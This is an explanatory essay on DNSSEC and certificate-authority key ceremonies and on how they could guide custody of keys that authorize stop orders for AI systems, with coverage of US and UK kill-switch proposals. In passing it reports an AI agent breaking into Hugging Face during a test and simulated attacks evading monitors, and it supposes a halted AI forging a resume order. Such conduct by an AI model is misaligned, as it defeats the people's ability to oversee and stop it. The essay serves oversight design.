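# Root key signing ceremonies as a model for holding the keys that stop AI systems

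## What a root key is and why an AI stop order might need one

A root key is a secret number used to digitally sign other keys so that computers will trust them. Computers rely on a small number of root keys to decide which internet names, websites and software updates are genuine. A thief with a root key could impersonate almost anyone who depends on it, and losing one could disable everything beneath it. The organizations that hold root keys therefore create and use them in key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed and recorded meetings where several people must act together. Lawmakers and AI companies are now working out how to halt an AI system that behaves dangerously. If they use a stop order, which is a signed instruction to halt or restrict the system, somebody must hold the private key that makes the order valid (the stop key). It is unclear whether ceremony practices would suit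 a stop key, because its holders may need to use it within minutes.

### Keys, signatures and the chain of trust

Digital signatures depend on a key pair. The holder keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

RSA, one of the oldest signature methods still in wide use, can be worked by hand with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The signer first reduces the message to a short number, its digest, say 4. The signer then raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a recipient raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the message so that its digest became 5, the check would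 still give 4 and the recipient would reject the message. Anyone can break this toy version, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the private key can be worked out from those two factors. In a typical real key, the number in place of 33 has more than 600 digits, and forging a signature is at most as hard as factoring that number.

A verifier is a system that checks a signature before it accepts a record or obeys an order. The check establishes that the holder of a particular private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. A forger can make a new key pair in a second, sign the words "shut down", and attach the public key with a note claiming that it belongs to the government. So the verifier needs at least one public key that it received beforehand, by a route its owners trust. This key, called the trust anchor, is the public half of a root key, and engineers install it in every verifier.

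In a fictional example, a data center's control computer pauses an AI system when it receives a valid stop order. Its engineers have installed one trust anchor, that of a safety agency. In January the agency uses its root key to sign a short statement that identifies the public key of its duty desk and authorizes the desk to order pauses at this site until 31 March. In February the duty desk signs an order to pause system 7, with the time and a serial number in the text. The control computer first checks the January statement against the trust anchor. It then confirms that the permission has not expired and that it covers pauses. Next it checks the order's signature using the duty desk's public key from the statement. Last, it compares the serial number with those of earlier orders. Without that step, an attacker who had recorded a genuine order could send it again later, and the signature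 would still be valid.

Engineers call this arrangement a chain of trust, and it can have more than two links. The duty desk's key is a delegated key. It stays ready for use, and the root key's signature gives it authority that is limited in scope and time. The root key could have stayed in a safe throughout the February emergency.

Root keys usually sit inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs without revealing it. An intruder could not steal the key but might trick the HSM into signing something. To make this harder, the owners can add a quorum, a rule that at least *m* of the *n* keyholders must take part before the key will work. Under a two-of-three rule, one dishonest holder cannot sign alone and one absent holder cannot prevent a signing. In general, a quorum withstands *m* − 1 dishonest holders and *n* − *m* absent ones.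 Raising *m* makes forgery harder but also makes it more likely that too few holders will be available, which is a problem for a key that somebody may need at any hour.

### What the existing root keys protect

The best-documented root key protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The original system could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send people who typed their bank's name to a copy of the bank's site. DNSSEC, a later addition, attaches signatures to the answers. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists top-level domains such as .org and .uk. The DNSSEC root key, called the key signing key (KSK), signs only the list of keys valid for that zone. Another key on the list, the zone signing key (ZSK), signs the zone's contents, which include a fingerprint of the key for .org.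 The operator of .org vouches in turn for example.org. Someone who stole the KSK and could also tamper with internet traffic could forge the answer for any name. If nobody could use the KSK, the existing signatures would eventually expire and the servers that check them would reject genuine answers. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, keeps the KSK in hardware security modules that need three of seven outside volunteers to activate them.

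Certificate authorities use root keys to help browsers verify websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that site. A certificate authority normally signs this statement with an intermediate key, which it has certified with its root key. Browser and operating system makers ship the trust anchors with their software. Unlike DNSSEC, this system has many roots, and most can be used to certify any website. A thief with one authority's root key could therefore impersonate sites that had never done business with that authority, until browser makers withdrew its trust anchor. Authorities also certify software makers, so a thief with a root key used for that purpose could make malicious programs look legitimate.

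### Forged orders and late orders

If anyone can forge a stop order, an attacker can use one for sabotage. By imitating the right official, the attacker could cut hospitals, banks and power companies off from an AI system they have come to depend on, without breaking into it. Emergencies make imitation easier. *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026), a report on new British rules for cyber incidents, includes a warning from the email company Exclaimer that customers may struggle to tell genuine incident notices from fraudulent ones. In Exclaimer's survey of 1,000 British adults, 46% had at some time doubted that a message was genuine. The company sells email products and surveyed ordinary consumers, so the figure is weak evidence about data center staff. But its advice to set up trusted channels before an incident, and to give recipients an independent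 way to check a warning, also applies to stop orders.

An order to resume needs the same protection. Otherwise, an intruder or the halted system itself could forge one and end the stop almost immediately.

The opposite failure is an order that nobody can issue in time. Every safeguard against forgery adds a person to wake, a safe to open or a device that might fail. These delays matter little for existing root keys, because their holders use them on a published timetable. ICANN holds ceremonies about four times a year, participants book their travel in advance, and each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead. Even the emergency target for the DNSSEC root is 48 hours. The holders of a stop key may go years without using it and then need it without warning because of an accident, an attacker or a misbehaving AI system. An intelligent adversary would prefer to act when the keyholders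 were hard to reach, such as during a flight.

This difference affects reliability as well as speed. A quarterly ceremony also serves as a test, so participants can discover a forgotten PIN or a dead battery while there is still time to fix the problem. An unused stop key gets no such test unless its holders arrange one.

Some stop orders may not need a root key. An engineer pausing a model on the company's own machines can log in with ordinary credentials. An official who knows the right person at an AI company can phone them, and that person can call back to confirm. Signatures become useful when an order passes between organizations, when it must reach many sites at once, or when a machine must act on it before anyone can answer the phone. A root key then makes it possible to replace a lost or stolen stop key without visiting every verifier.

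### The American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, would let the federal government order a shutdown. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A draft dated 13 July, published by Lieu's office, applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

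Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a model to produce answers or actions), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an older version. The draft also lists the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure as a consideration, so its drafters evidently saw that a stop can itself do harm.

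The Secretary may give an order, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, concealment of the system's capabilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary had no other source of information, that delay could easily be longer than the time needed to sign an order.

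The draft sets no specific time limit for the stop. A company that receives an order must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its telemetry, notify operators and users to the extent it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The draft implies how quickly the company must stop the system only through this duty to confirm.

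A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to obey the order while contesting it, which is sensible for an emergency power because the system could otherwise keep running during the challenge. Fines of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, would add to the pressure to comply. An impostor with a convincing order would benefit from that pressure.

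Yet the draft contains no provision on how a company should authenticate an order, who should hold the credentials for issuing one, or what to do if someone steals them. The only checks it provides for come after a company confirms that it has complied, when the Secretary must verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The omission is a little odd, because the definition of a covered incident includes sabotage of a "lawful instruction" to shut down, and somebody has to be able to tell which instructions are lawful. But it may be harmless, since statutes often leave technical details to regulators. The draft would have the department publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, and these could specify signatures. The revenue threshold would also probably leave so few companies within the law that phone calls to known contacts might be enough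 at first.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He and Moran had introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article also points to a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents within structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

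*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, states that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking capabilities. This is the sponsors' account, given in support of their bill. If it is right, a US government order has already stopped frontier models without any procedure designed for the purpose.

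### The British amendment

A British proposal came closer to the problem of authentication. In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State, a government minister, order the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems within them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, for instance to essential services or human life. A report to Parliament would be due within seven days.

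The regulations would have to make data center operators install the necessary equipment, provide secure communication channels for the minister's use, and hold regular emergency exercises to ensure that a direction "can be received safely and implemented". The exercises would provide practice, since a stop key is not routinely used. The channels address part of the forgery problem, because a secure channel can protect a message in transit and identify the machine at the other end. But it does not by itself show that the person at that machine had the authority to send the message, or leave a signed order that a third party could check afterwards. NC12 contains no rule on signatures, on who would hold the minister's credentials or on how many people must agree, and it sets no deadline for carrying out a direction. Operators could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements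 or order compensation. They would need to complete a post-mortem before resuming operations, but the clause does not specify how anyone would authenticate permission to restart.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that eleven other MPs from several parties and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. The bill completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026 and moved to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, which suggests that NC12 had not entered the bill. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* describes his proposal as covering both dangerous AI systems and data centers.

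UK ministers rejected the idea in September. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that they thought blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This objection is much stronger for a model that runs abroad than for one running in a British data center, where a stop would at least remove the machines it was using. Ministers had not ruled out every power of this kind. The same month, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

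Peers defeated the government twice on the bill in October, but the votes concerned regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The shutdown power therefore seems to have dropped out, though the bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due to return to the Lords on 7 December 2026, according to Business Quarter.

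### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI has set the most exact time limit, in the response procedure it rebuilt after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* outlines the procedure. An AI monitor reads the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. If the responders don't identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems.

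Under OpenAI's rule, doubt that lasts half an hour leads to a pause, whereas under the American bill a system keeps running until officials have made a determination and issued an order. A company can pause its own agents more easily than a government can order a stop that might cut off a hospital, because a false alarm would only lose the company some work. The half-hour limit is still a usable benchmark for the DNSSEC root, whose 48-hour emergency target is 96 times as long.

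The half hour also starts only when the monitor raises an alert, so signing faster doesn't help against an attack that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes tests in which 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped the company's monitoring in all ten trials. The monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time.

Axios also describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Such controls may make a separate stop key unnecessary within one company. The article does not explain what credentials OpenAI's responders use or how many responders must agree, and it does not mention a key ceremony. Neither the American draft nor NC12 provides for a ceremony. Developers do not usually publish their internal security arrangements, so a company could hold a stop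 key under strict controls without outsiders knowing. But outsiders could not then check how the company had created the key or how many copies existed, and key ceremonies are held in public largely to allow those checks.

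## Creating the key in front of witnesses

Nothing in a private key shows whether it has been copied, so any evidence about hidden copies has to come from a record of the key's creation. One of the fullest public records is for KSK-2024, the newest DNSSEC root key. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, created it on 26 April 2024 at a secure facility in Culpeper, Virginia.

### Preparing for the ceremony

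IANA needed a new key because it needed new hardware. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), the manufacturer of its HSMs had stopped making them, and the old devices could not transfer a private key to another manufacturer's product. That restriction makes theft harder, but it also forced IANA to change the key when it changed suppliers. IANA had already generated a successor on the old hardware in 2023, and it now planned to destroy that key unused.

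ICANN (2024) announced the ceremony's date two months ahead. On 15 March Foley (2024), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced revised rules for the new HSMs, and on 27 March staff tested the devices on camera. Publishing the rules before the ceremony was important because rules written afterwards could have been made to fit whatever had happened.

The test guards against a swapped device. A counterfeit HSM could generate keys its builder already knew, and nothing later in the ceremony would expose it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), written for the previous model, requires staff to compare the device's serial number and the number on its sealed shipping bag with numbers the manufacturer supplies separately. Anyone who swapped the device on its way to Virginia would also have to falsify those numbers.

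Everyone at a ceremony works from a script that sets out the steps for each role. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025), the page for a later ceremony, advises observers to read the draft beforehand. An insider who wanted a private copy of the key would have to add a step, and anyone following along could see that it wasn't in the script. Some departures from the script are innocent, such as when a safe jams or a device fails. The ceremony administrator, who leads the meeting, then consults an internal witness and decides what to do, and IANA classes the event as an incident. IANA later publishes an annotated copy of the script next to the draft so readers can compare the two.

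### Making the key and its backups

The computer that controls the HSM has no network connection and starts from a disk. An intruder cannot reach it from outside but might have altered the disk beforehand. Altered software could make a backup nobody asked for, or display the fingerprint of a key the attacker already held. To prevent this, IANA publishes the disk's entire contents as a single file, called a disk image, with the file's hash, a 64-character digest. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, so if the disk in the room has the published hash, it holds the published software.

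If the ceremony computer starts from a suspect disk and then calculates that disk's hash, altered software could simply display the expected value. Checking the disk on a second machine avoids this. In a 2014 script from PCH, an organization that signs many domains, a participant also reads the disk's checksum aloud, an outside witness writes it down, and they compare it with the one from an earlier ceremony.

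A matching hash still does not show that the published software is trustworthy. IANA therefore also publishes the source code, and has designed the build process so that anyone who repeats it should get a disk image with the same hash. A different hash would be grounds for suspicion, although harmless differences in the builder's settings can also cause one. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) also requires outside experts to review the critical parts of the signing software. They must certify, among other things, that its design prevents anyone from bypassing the security functions.

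The HSM then generates the key internally. In IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025), the computer's program only sends a request and receives the public key's fingerprint (its hash) and a short identifying number. ICANN's rules allow the private key to leave the HSM only in encrypted form, for backup, so a dishonest operator at the keyboard has nothing readable to copy. The rules also require tests of the two prime numbers that an RSA key depends on (3 and 11 in the toy example with 33). After testing, the chance that either number is not prime must be less than 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in a million trillion trillion.

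An attacker could also leave the real private key alone and substitute a different public key. An insider might create a key pair at home and put its public half in the file that goes on IANA's website. Every verifier that installed the file would then accept the insider's signatures. To guard against this, the 2022 procedure has staff announce the new key's fingerprint to the witnesses during the ceremony. Each witness can write it down and later compare it with the published trust anchor. To pass that check, the insider would need a second key with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. ICANN accepts proof given directly to witnesses as one way to distribute a trust anchor, and witnesses may pass it on to their own communities.

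Staff next copy the key to the other HSM on site and to backup devices, two for each of IANA's two facilities. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) lists two new HSMs for Virginia and four backup devices, so under this procedure the key would have been on six devices by the end of the day. Witnesses can count the devices and notice if there is a seventh. Making another copy later would be difficult, because the new HSMs make a backup only with two kinds of credentials, which outside volunteers hold.

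The backup devices go into tamper-evident bags, which show damage if someone opens them. The bags do not prevent theft, but they make secret tampering much harder. Participants seal, sign and label each bag. Each bag also has a serial number, because a thief could otherwise cut it open, copy or replace the contents, and seal everything in a new bag. ICANN's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts* (2012), written for teaching, has participants read the numbers aloud and match them with the script from the previous ceremony.

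Finally, the witnesses attest that the ceremony followed the procedure. IANA uses trained internal witnesses, other members of staff, and external witnesses with no ties to ICANN. In the teaching script, participants sign one officer's copy and add their name, citizenship, and the date and time. Anyone falsifying the record afterwards would have to forge these signatures or persuade the witnesses to lie.

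### Carrying the key to California

IANA keeps a second facility in El Segundo, California, so that a fire or an earthquake at one site cannot disable the root. The signing equipment never connects to a network, so somebody has to carry the key there. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) assigns this to IANA staff in trusted roles. Under the 2022 procedure, every courier initials every package, the couriers should not travel as a group, and all of them check the bags on arrival. One dishonest courier would therefore have to get a damaged or substituted bag past the others.

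Two days after the ceremony in Virginia, IANA filmed a "media deposit", in which staff lock a backup in an equipment safe. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) covers the next stage, on 17 July, when staff in El Segundo imported the two backup devices meant for that site. Later that month, IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* published the public key for software makers to install. ICANN planned to start signing with the key in October 2026. IANA's policy forbids putting a key into service until every backup has reached its destination.

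If IANA loses the chain of custody (the unbroken record of who held an item and when) for any backup in transit, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Suppose a courier leaves a bag in a hotel safe overnight and finds the seal torn in the morning. Even if the device is still inside, works, and matches the other backups, someone may have copied the key, because copying does not change the original. IANA could rule that out only with an unbroken record, which it no longer has.

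Discarding the key makes sense even though the backup device encrypts it and a thief would also need credentials from several volunteers, because the thief could keep the copy for years and wait for the credentials to leak or for someone to find a flaw in the device. Replacing the key is also easiest during delivery. No verifier trusts it yet, so IANA could throw it away and hold another ceremony. Once millions of machines have installed the trust anchor, replacing it takes several years. ICANN's definition of a compromise accordingly includes a suspected breach in which someone may have lost control of sensitive information.

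### Certificate authorities

Certificate authorities create root keys in a similar way, but usually with fewer witnesses. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has long required an authority to write and follow a script for generating a root key. Either a qualified auditor must watch or the authority must film the whole process. Either way, an auditor must then give an opinion on whether the authority followed the script and protected the key. The rules also require a physically secure location, control by more than one person, and a log.

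Browser makers are the most important readers of the auditor's opinion, because they decide whether to ship the new trust anchor, and ordinary users depend on their judgment. This is reasonable where there are many roots, since a browser maker can reject one authority and websites can move to another. The DNSSEC root has no alternative, which may be one reason ICANN opens its ceremonies to everyone. A government stop key would have no alternative either, because a data center could not choose a different government.

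Some newer services work more openly than the Forum requires. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has five root keyholders, each with a separate key on a small hardware token, and by default three of them must sign. The ceremony runs as automated workflows in a GitHub code repository, where outsiders can read the instructions. Because each holder has a different key, nobody has to carry copies of a single root key between sites, and if one token is lost, four remain. However, a token that a holder carries has less physical protection than a key kept in a safe room.

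### What the public can check

IANA has room for only a few observers at a root ceremony, but it broadcasts the ceremony live and publishes recordings afterwards. For KSK-2024, the public can download both versions of the script, the disk image and its hash, a log of the key generation (under two kilobytes), a longer log from the signing computer, and more than 12 gigabytes of footage from three cameras. Foley's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 53-1 & 53-2 Materials* (2024) announced the publication of these records eleven days after the ceremony. IANA still publishes such records. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) offers the same kinds from August 2026, along with a certificate that critical components of two old HSMs had been destroyed.

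Any viewer can save the live broadcast and compare it with the official footage, so it would be hard for IANA to remove part of the recording unnoticed. Outside witnesses in the room can look directly at a screen or bag that a camera shows badly. The logs let people check details that nobody could follow by eye, such as the exact commands and their order.

Observers also need to know what staff are supposed to do. IANA announced in its *Root Zone KSK supporting documentation update* (2021) that it would publish all the policies, plans and procedures for the root key, as well as the general practice statement. An outsider can now look up a rule, find the matching step in the script, and watch staff carry it out.

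Cameras at ceremonies cover only a few days a year. For the rest of the year, the public relies mainly on an annual audit by an accounting firm, whose report ICANN publishes. The firm must be independent of ICANN, of Verisign (the company that holds the ZSK) and of Verisign's own auditor, and its staff may not help to control the KSK. It examines physical conditions at the facilities as well as key management. ICANN pays for the audit, as is normal for audits of this kind, so the firm is not perfectly independent, but it can inspect records that ICANN keeps confidential from the public.

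### What observers must take on trust

Nobody watching a ceremony can see inside the HSM. Suppose its manufacturer had rigged the random number generator so that it could produce only a million different keys. Each would look normal, pass the tests for prime numbers and have its own fingerprint. The manufacturer could generate the same million keys on its own computers and find the private key that matched the published public key, without touching the device after the sale. *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, from the DNS software developer NLnet Labs, includes good randomness among the things that designers of an offline ceremony must consider.

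Buyers normally rely on certification, in which a laboratory tests a model of HSM against a government standard. Even a thorough test cannot show that a particular unit matches the one tested. The HSM model for KSK-2024 was not yet certified when ICANN set out its plans in February 2024. IANA judged that it could generate the key anyway, as long as the certificate arrived before it used the key. It called the risk low "given the vendor's reputation".

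IANA also accepted a device with a lower level of certification than before. The highest level requires a device to erase its keys if it detects an attempt to open its case, even when it is switched off. IANA argued that this protection depends on a battery that could fail, and that it would respond to a break-in at the facility the same way with either model. Both decisions seem defensible, and IANA explained them publicly before the ceremony. But watching the ceremony, however carefully, could not have shown an observer whether they were right.

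The same limit applies to some of the software. The ceremony computer communicates with the HSM through its manufacturer's library. Rebuilding the disk image can confirm that it contains the expected library, but not that the library does only what the manufacturer claims.

A sceptic could go further and call the whole event theater. Safes, cameras and numbered bags look impressive whether or not they protect anything. Few people will watch hours of footage of someone typing, and a volunteer who has flown in for the day may be reluctant to object. ICANN and its affiliate also write the ceremony's rules. An organization with poor security could copy all the visible parts and falsely reassure people.

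BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* answers that the root ceremony is "a control surface, not a magic event", and points to the archive of scripts, logs, signed outputs and video. This is a good reply for the parts of the process that leave evidence. Not everyone has to watch, because one competent critic can rebuild the disk image, look for a missing step or compare the bag numbers from two ceremonies, even years later. The possibility of being caught also gives staff a reason to follow the script when nobody seems to be paying attention. But the reply does not address a rigged HSM. It also depends on publishing enough detail to make mistakes visible, so the sceptic's criticism would be fair if a company released only a short film of people opening a safe.

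BTW Media also argues that one approval cannot responsibly cover every stage of a key's life, from generation to destruction. A well-run generation ceremony is evidence about the key on that day, but it does not establish that the holders protected the key afterwards or used it properly.

### Creating a stop key

A stop key must exist long before anyone needs it, so its holders can choose when to create it. They could keep the root ceremony's script, offline computer, disk image, sealed backups and witnesses without slowing down a stop. A full day of preparation and checking is little time to spend on a key that may last for years.

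IANA has plans for creating a key quickly. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) applies the 48-hour emergency target to key generation as well. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff who cannot get into either facility generate a temporary key in an HSM elsewhere, film the event and create attestations. The holders of a stop key could mostly avoid having to generate a key in an emergency by creating a spare under the full procedure and storing it at another site, so that they would have a properly witnessed replacement if they lost the first key.

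The choice of witnesses deserves more thought than the choice of bags. DNSSEC has far too many verifiers for all their owners to attend. A stop key might have only a few dozen, so each AI company or data center operator could send an engineer. The engineers could write down the fingerprint as the HSM displayed it, then check the trust anchor against it before installing it. That would largely remove the danger of a substituted key. These witnesses would also have a strong interest in preventing forged orders, because their own systems would obey such orders. A government that chose all the witnesses from its own staff would lose this benefit.

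External review of the software matters even more for a key that stops an AI system than for DNSSEC. An AI company might use its own models to write code, so the system the key is meant to stop could have helped write the software that creates the key. Outside reviewers, ideally using different tools, would have a better chance than the company's staff of finding a subtle flaw. A reproducible disk image would let them confirm that the code used at the ceremony was the code they had reviewed.

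The holders could also reduce their dependence on one HSM manufacturer by generating two keys in devices from different makers and having verifiers require a signature from each. A rigged random number generator in one device would then not be enough to forge a stop order. But a failure of either device could block a genuine order, so each would need its own backups within easy reach. Because a stop order may be needed within minutes, this seems worthwhile only for the root key and not for the delegated keys that duty staff use every day.

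Publication needs the most adaptation. Under ICANN's practice statement, confidential information already includes private keys, the information needed to recover them, signatures prepared for future use, and details of the security measures around its hardware and software. A stop key's record should leave out more, because attackers may want to prevent the key's use as well as steal it. Delaying a DNSSEC keyholder would usually cause only inconvenience, but an attacker who knew where a stop key's holders lived, which phones they used and who was on duty could keep them from responding in time.

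The public record could still include the script, the software and its hash, the public key's fingerprint, the number of holders, the quorum, and the auditor's report. It should omit the holders' home addresses, current locations, contact details and duty roster, and the routes of backups in transit. An auditor could check these details in private and confirm that the holders were real, reachable and independent of one another. If a live stream would reveal too much, the organizers could film the ceremony in segments and publish each segment's hash the same day. They could then release only the segments that weren't sensitive, and anyone could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the released footage since.

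IANA's openness sometimes depends on arrangements that a stop key would not have. IANA publishes the PIN for every keyholder's smartcard (11223344) in its policy. This does little harm because the cards stay in locked boxes inside a safe. A stop-key holder who carried a card for use at short notice would need a secret PIN.

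## Dividing control among people who must act together

IANA can publish the PIN because a thief could do little with a card alone. To sign with the KSK, someone needs three cards, the HSM that the cards activate, and the cooperation of the people who open the room and the safes. ICANN's practice statement of April 2025 lists these barriers in order and sets a minimum of seven people in four roles.

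### The safe room, the safes and the cards

The ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. The room has two safes, one for the HSMs and backups and the other for deposit boxes. ICANN appoints two controllers for each safe, and one of them must be present to open it. Each of the seven Crypto Officers has a physical key to one deposit box, which contains that officer's smartcard in a numbered tamper-evident bag. Staff may not open any box unless three officers are present. Three cards then go into the HSM, one at a time, and IANA's policy requires enough officers to stay while the HSM is active.

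The seven people are an administrator, a witness, two safe controllers and three Crypto Officers. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles, so a small group cannot fill them all. ICANN also excludes anyone who helps control the ZSK. It checks each person's past employment, references and, where local law allows, credit records. It repeats these checks at least every five years. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), a manager reviews the list of administrators, witnesses and safe controllers every year, which should catch anyone who has changed jobs but kept their access.

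The officers take their box keys home and leave the cards in the safe, so someone who steals a box key still has to get into the room, and a safe controller who gets in still lacks a box key. The cards' PIN, 11223344, is a deliberate exception to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Password Policy* (2025), which otherwise forbids predictable passwords. Secret PINs would add a little protection, but each officer would have to remember one for the six months or more between ceremonies, and an officer who forgot it could not take part.

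A weakness of this arrangement is that a burglar who broke into both safes and three of the boxes would find everything needed to sign, and would already know the PIN. The seven-person rule restrains insiders, but only physical barriers, alarms and guards can stop someone who ignores it.

### Sharing a key that nobody knows

The Crypto Officers' cards activate a device that contains the whole KSK. Recovery Key Share Holders instead keep pieces of the key that encrypts the KSK's backups. If the HSMs failed, IANA would need five of the seven holders to rebuild that key before it could restore the KSK. For the newer HSMs, the practice statement also allows Crypto Officers to do this.

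Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, avoids two problems with cutting a key into seven strips. Each strip would reveal part of the key, and losing one would make the rest useless.

Suppose the secret is 7, chosen from the numbers 0 to 10, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks a second number at random from the same range, say 4, and tells nobody. They add 4 to the secret for holder 1, twice 4 for holder 2 and three times 4 for holder 3, which gives 11, 15 and 19. Each holder's share is the remainder after dividing their number by 11, so the shares are 0, 4 and 8.

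If holders 2 and 3 meet, they see that their shares differ by 4, so the random number was 4. They subtract it twice from holder 2's share and get −4. Adding 11 brings this back into the range and gives 7, the secret.

On their own, Holder 2 knows only that their share is 4. The secret could be 7 with a random number of 4, but it could equally be 0 with a random number of 2, or 1 with a random number of 7. Every possible secret fits exactly one random number, so the share reveals nothing about the secret, however powerful the holder's computer. On a graph, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and two points determine that line. A five-of-seven scheme uses much larger numbers and a curve that takes five points to determine.

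Anyone who combines the shares could keep a copy of the rebuilt key, so the shares should be combined only inside an HSM. Even if five share holders conspired and rebuilt the key elsewhere, they would have nothing to decrypt with it, because the backups are in a safe they could reach only with an administrator, a witness and a safe controller. In the mailing-list post *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, Amodio (2010) pointed out that the first share holders could not sign anything by themselves.

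Holders can also lose their shares. IANA takes a yearly inventory in which each holder must prove possession, and according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, holders travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update their cards. If three holders lost their shares, the other four could not rebuild the key. But a working HSM would still contain the key and could issue new shares, as long as IANA noticed the losses before the HSMs failed.

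### The chance of a conspiracy

ICANN claims that its combinations of people keep the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million, assuming 5% of trusted persons are dishonest. The same wording already appeared in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020). The practice statement does not show the calculation, but anyone can reconstruct it.

If each of the seven Crypto Officers has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, there is a 69.8% chance that none are, a 25.7% chance that exactly one is, and a 4.1% chance that exactly two are. The chance that at least three are dishonest is therefore about 0.38%, or one in 266.

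The conspirators also need one dishonest controller for each safe. A pair contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.0975. If there is one administrator and one witness, each is dishonest with probability 0.05. Multiplying everything together gives

0.0038 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00000009,

or about 9 in 100 million. That is some eleven times better than ICANN's claim.

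The recovery route is even harder to exploit. The chance that five of the seven share holders are dishonest is about 6 in a million, which would exceed the limit by itself. But the conspirators would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller for the safe with the backups, which lowers the chance to about 1.5 in a billion.

These results depend on how many people could serve as administrator or witness, which the practice statement doesn't give. If ICANN has three of each, conspirators can use whichever one is dishonest, and the main figure rises to 0.7 in a million. With four of each it is 1.2 in a million, so the claim fails. Conspirators could also choose the easier of the two facilities, each of which has its own Crypto Officers, and this could as much as double these numbers. The 5% is also a guess. At 10%, with a single administrator and a single witness, the chance is about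 one in 108,000, roughly a hundred times higher than at 5%.

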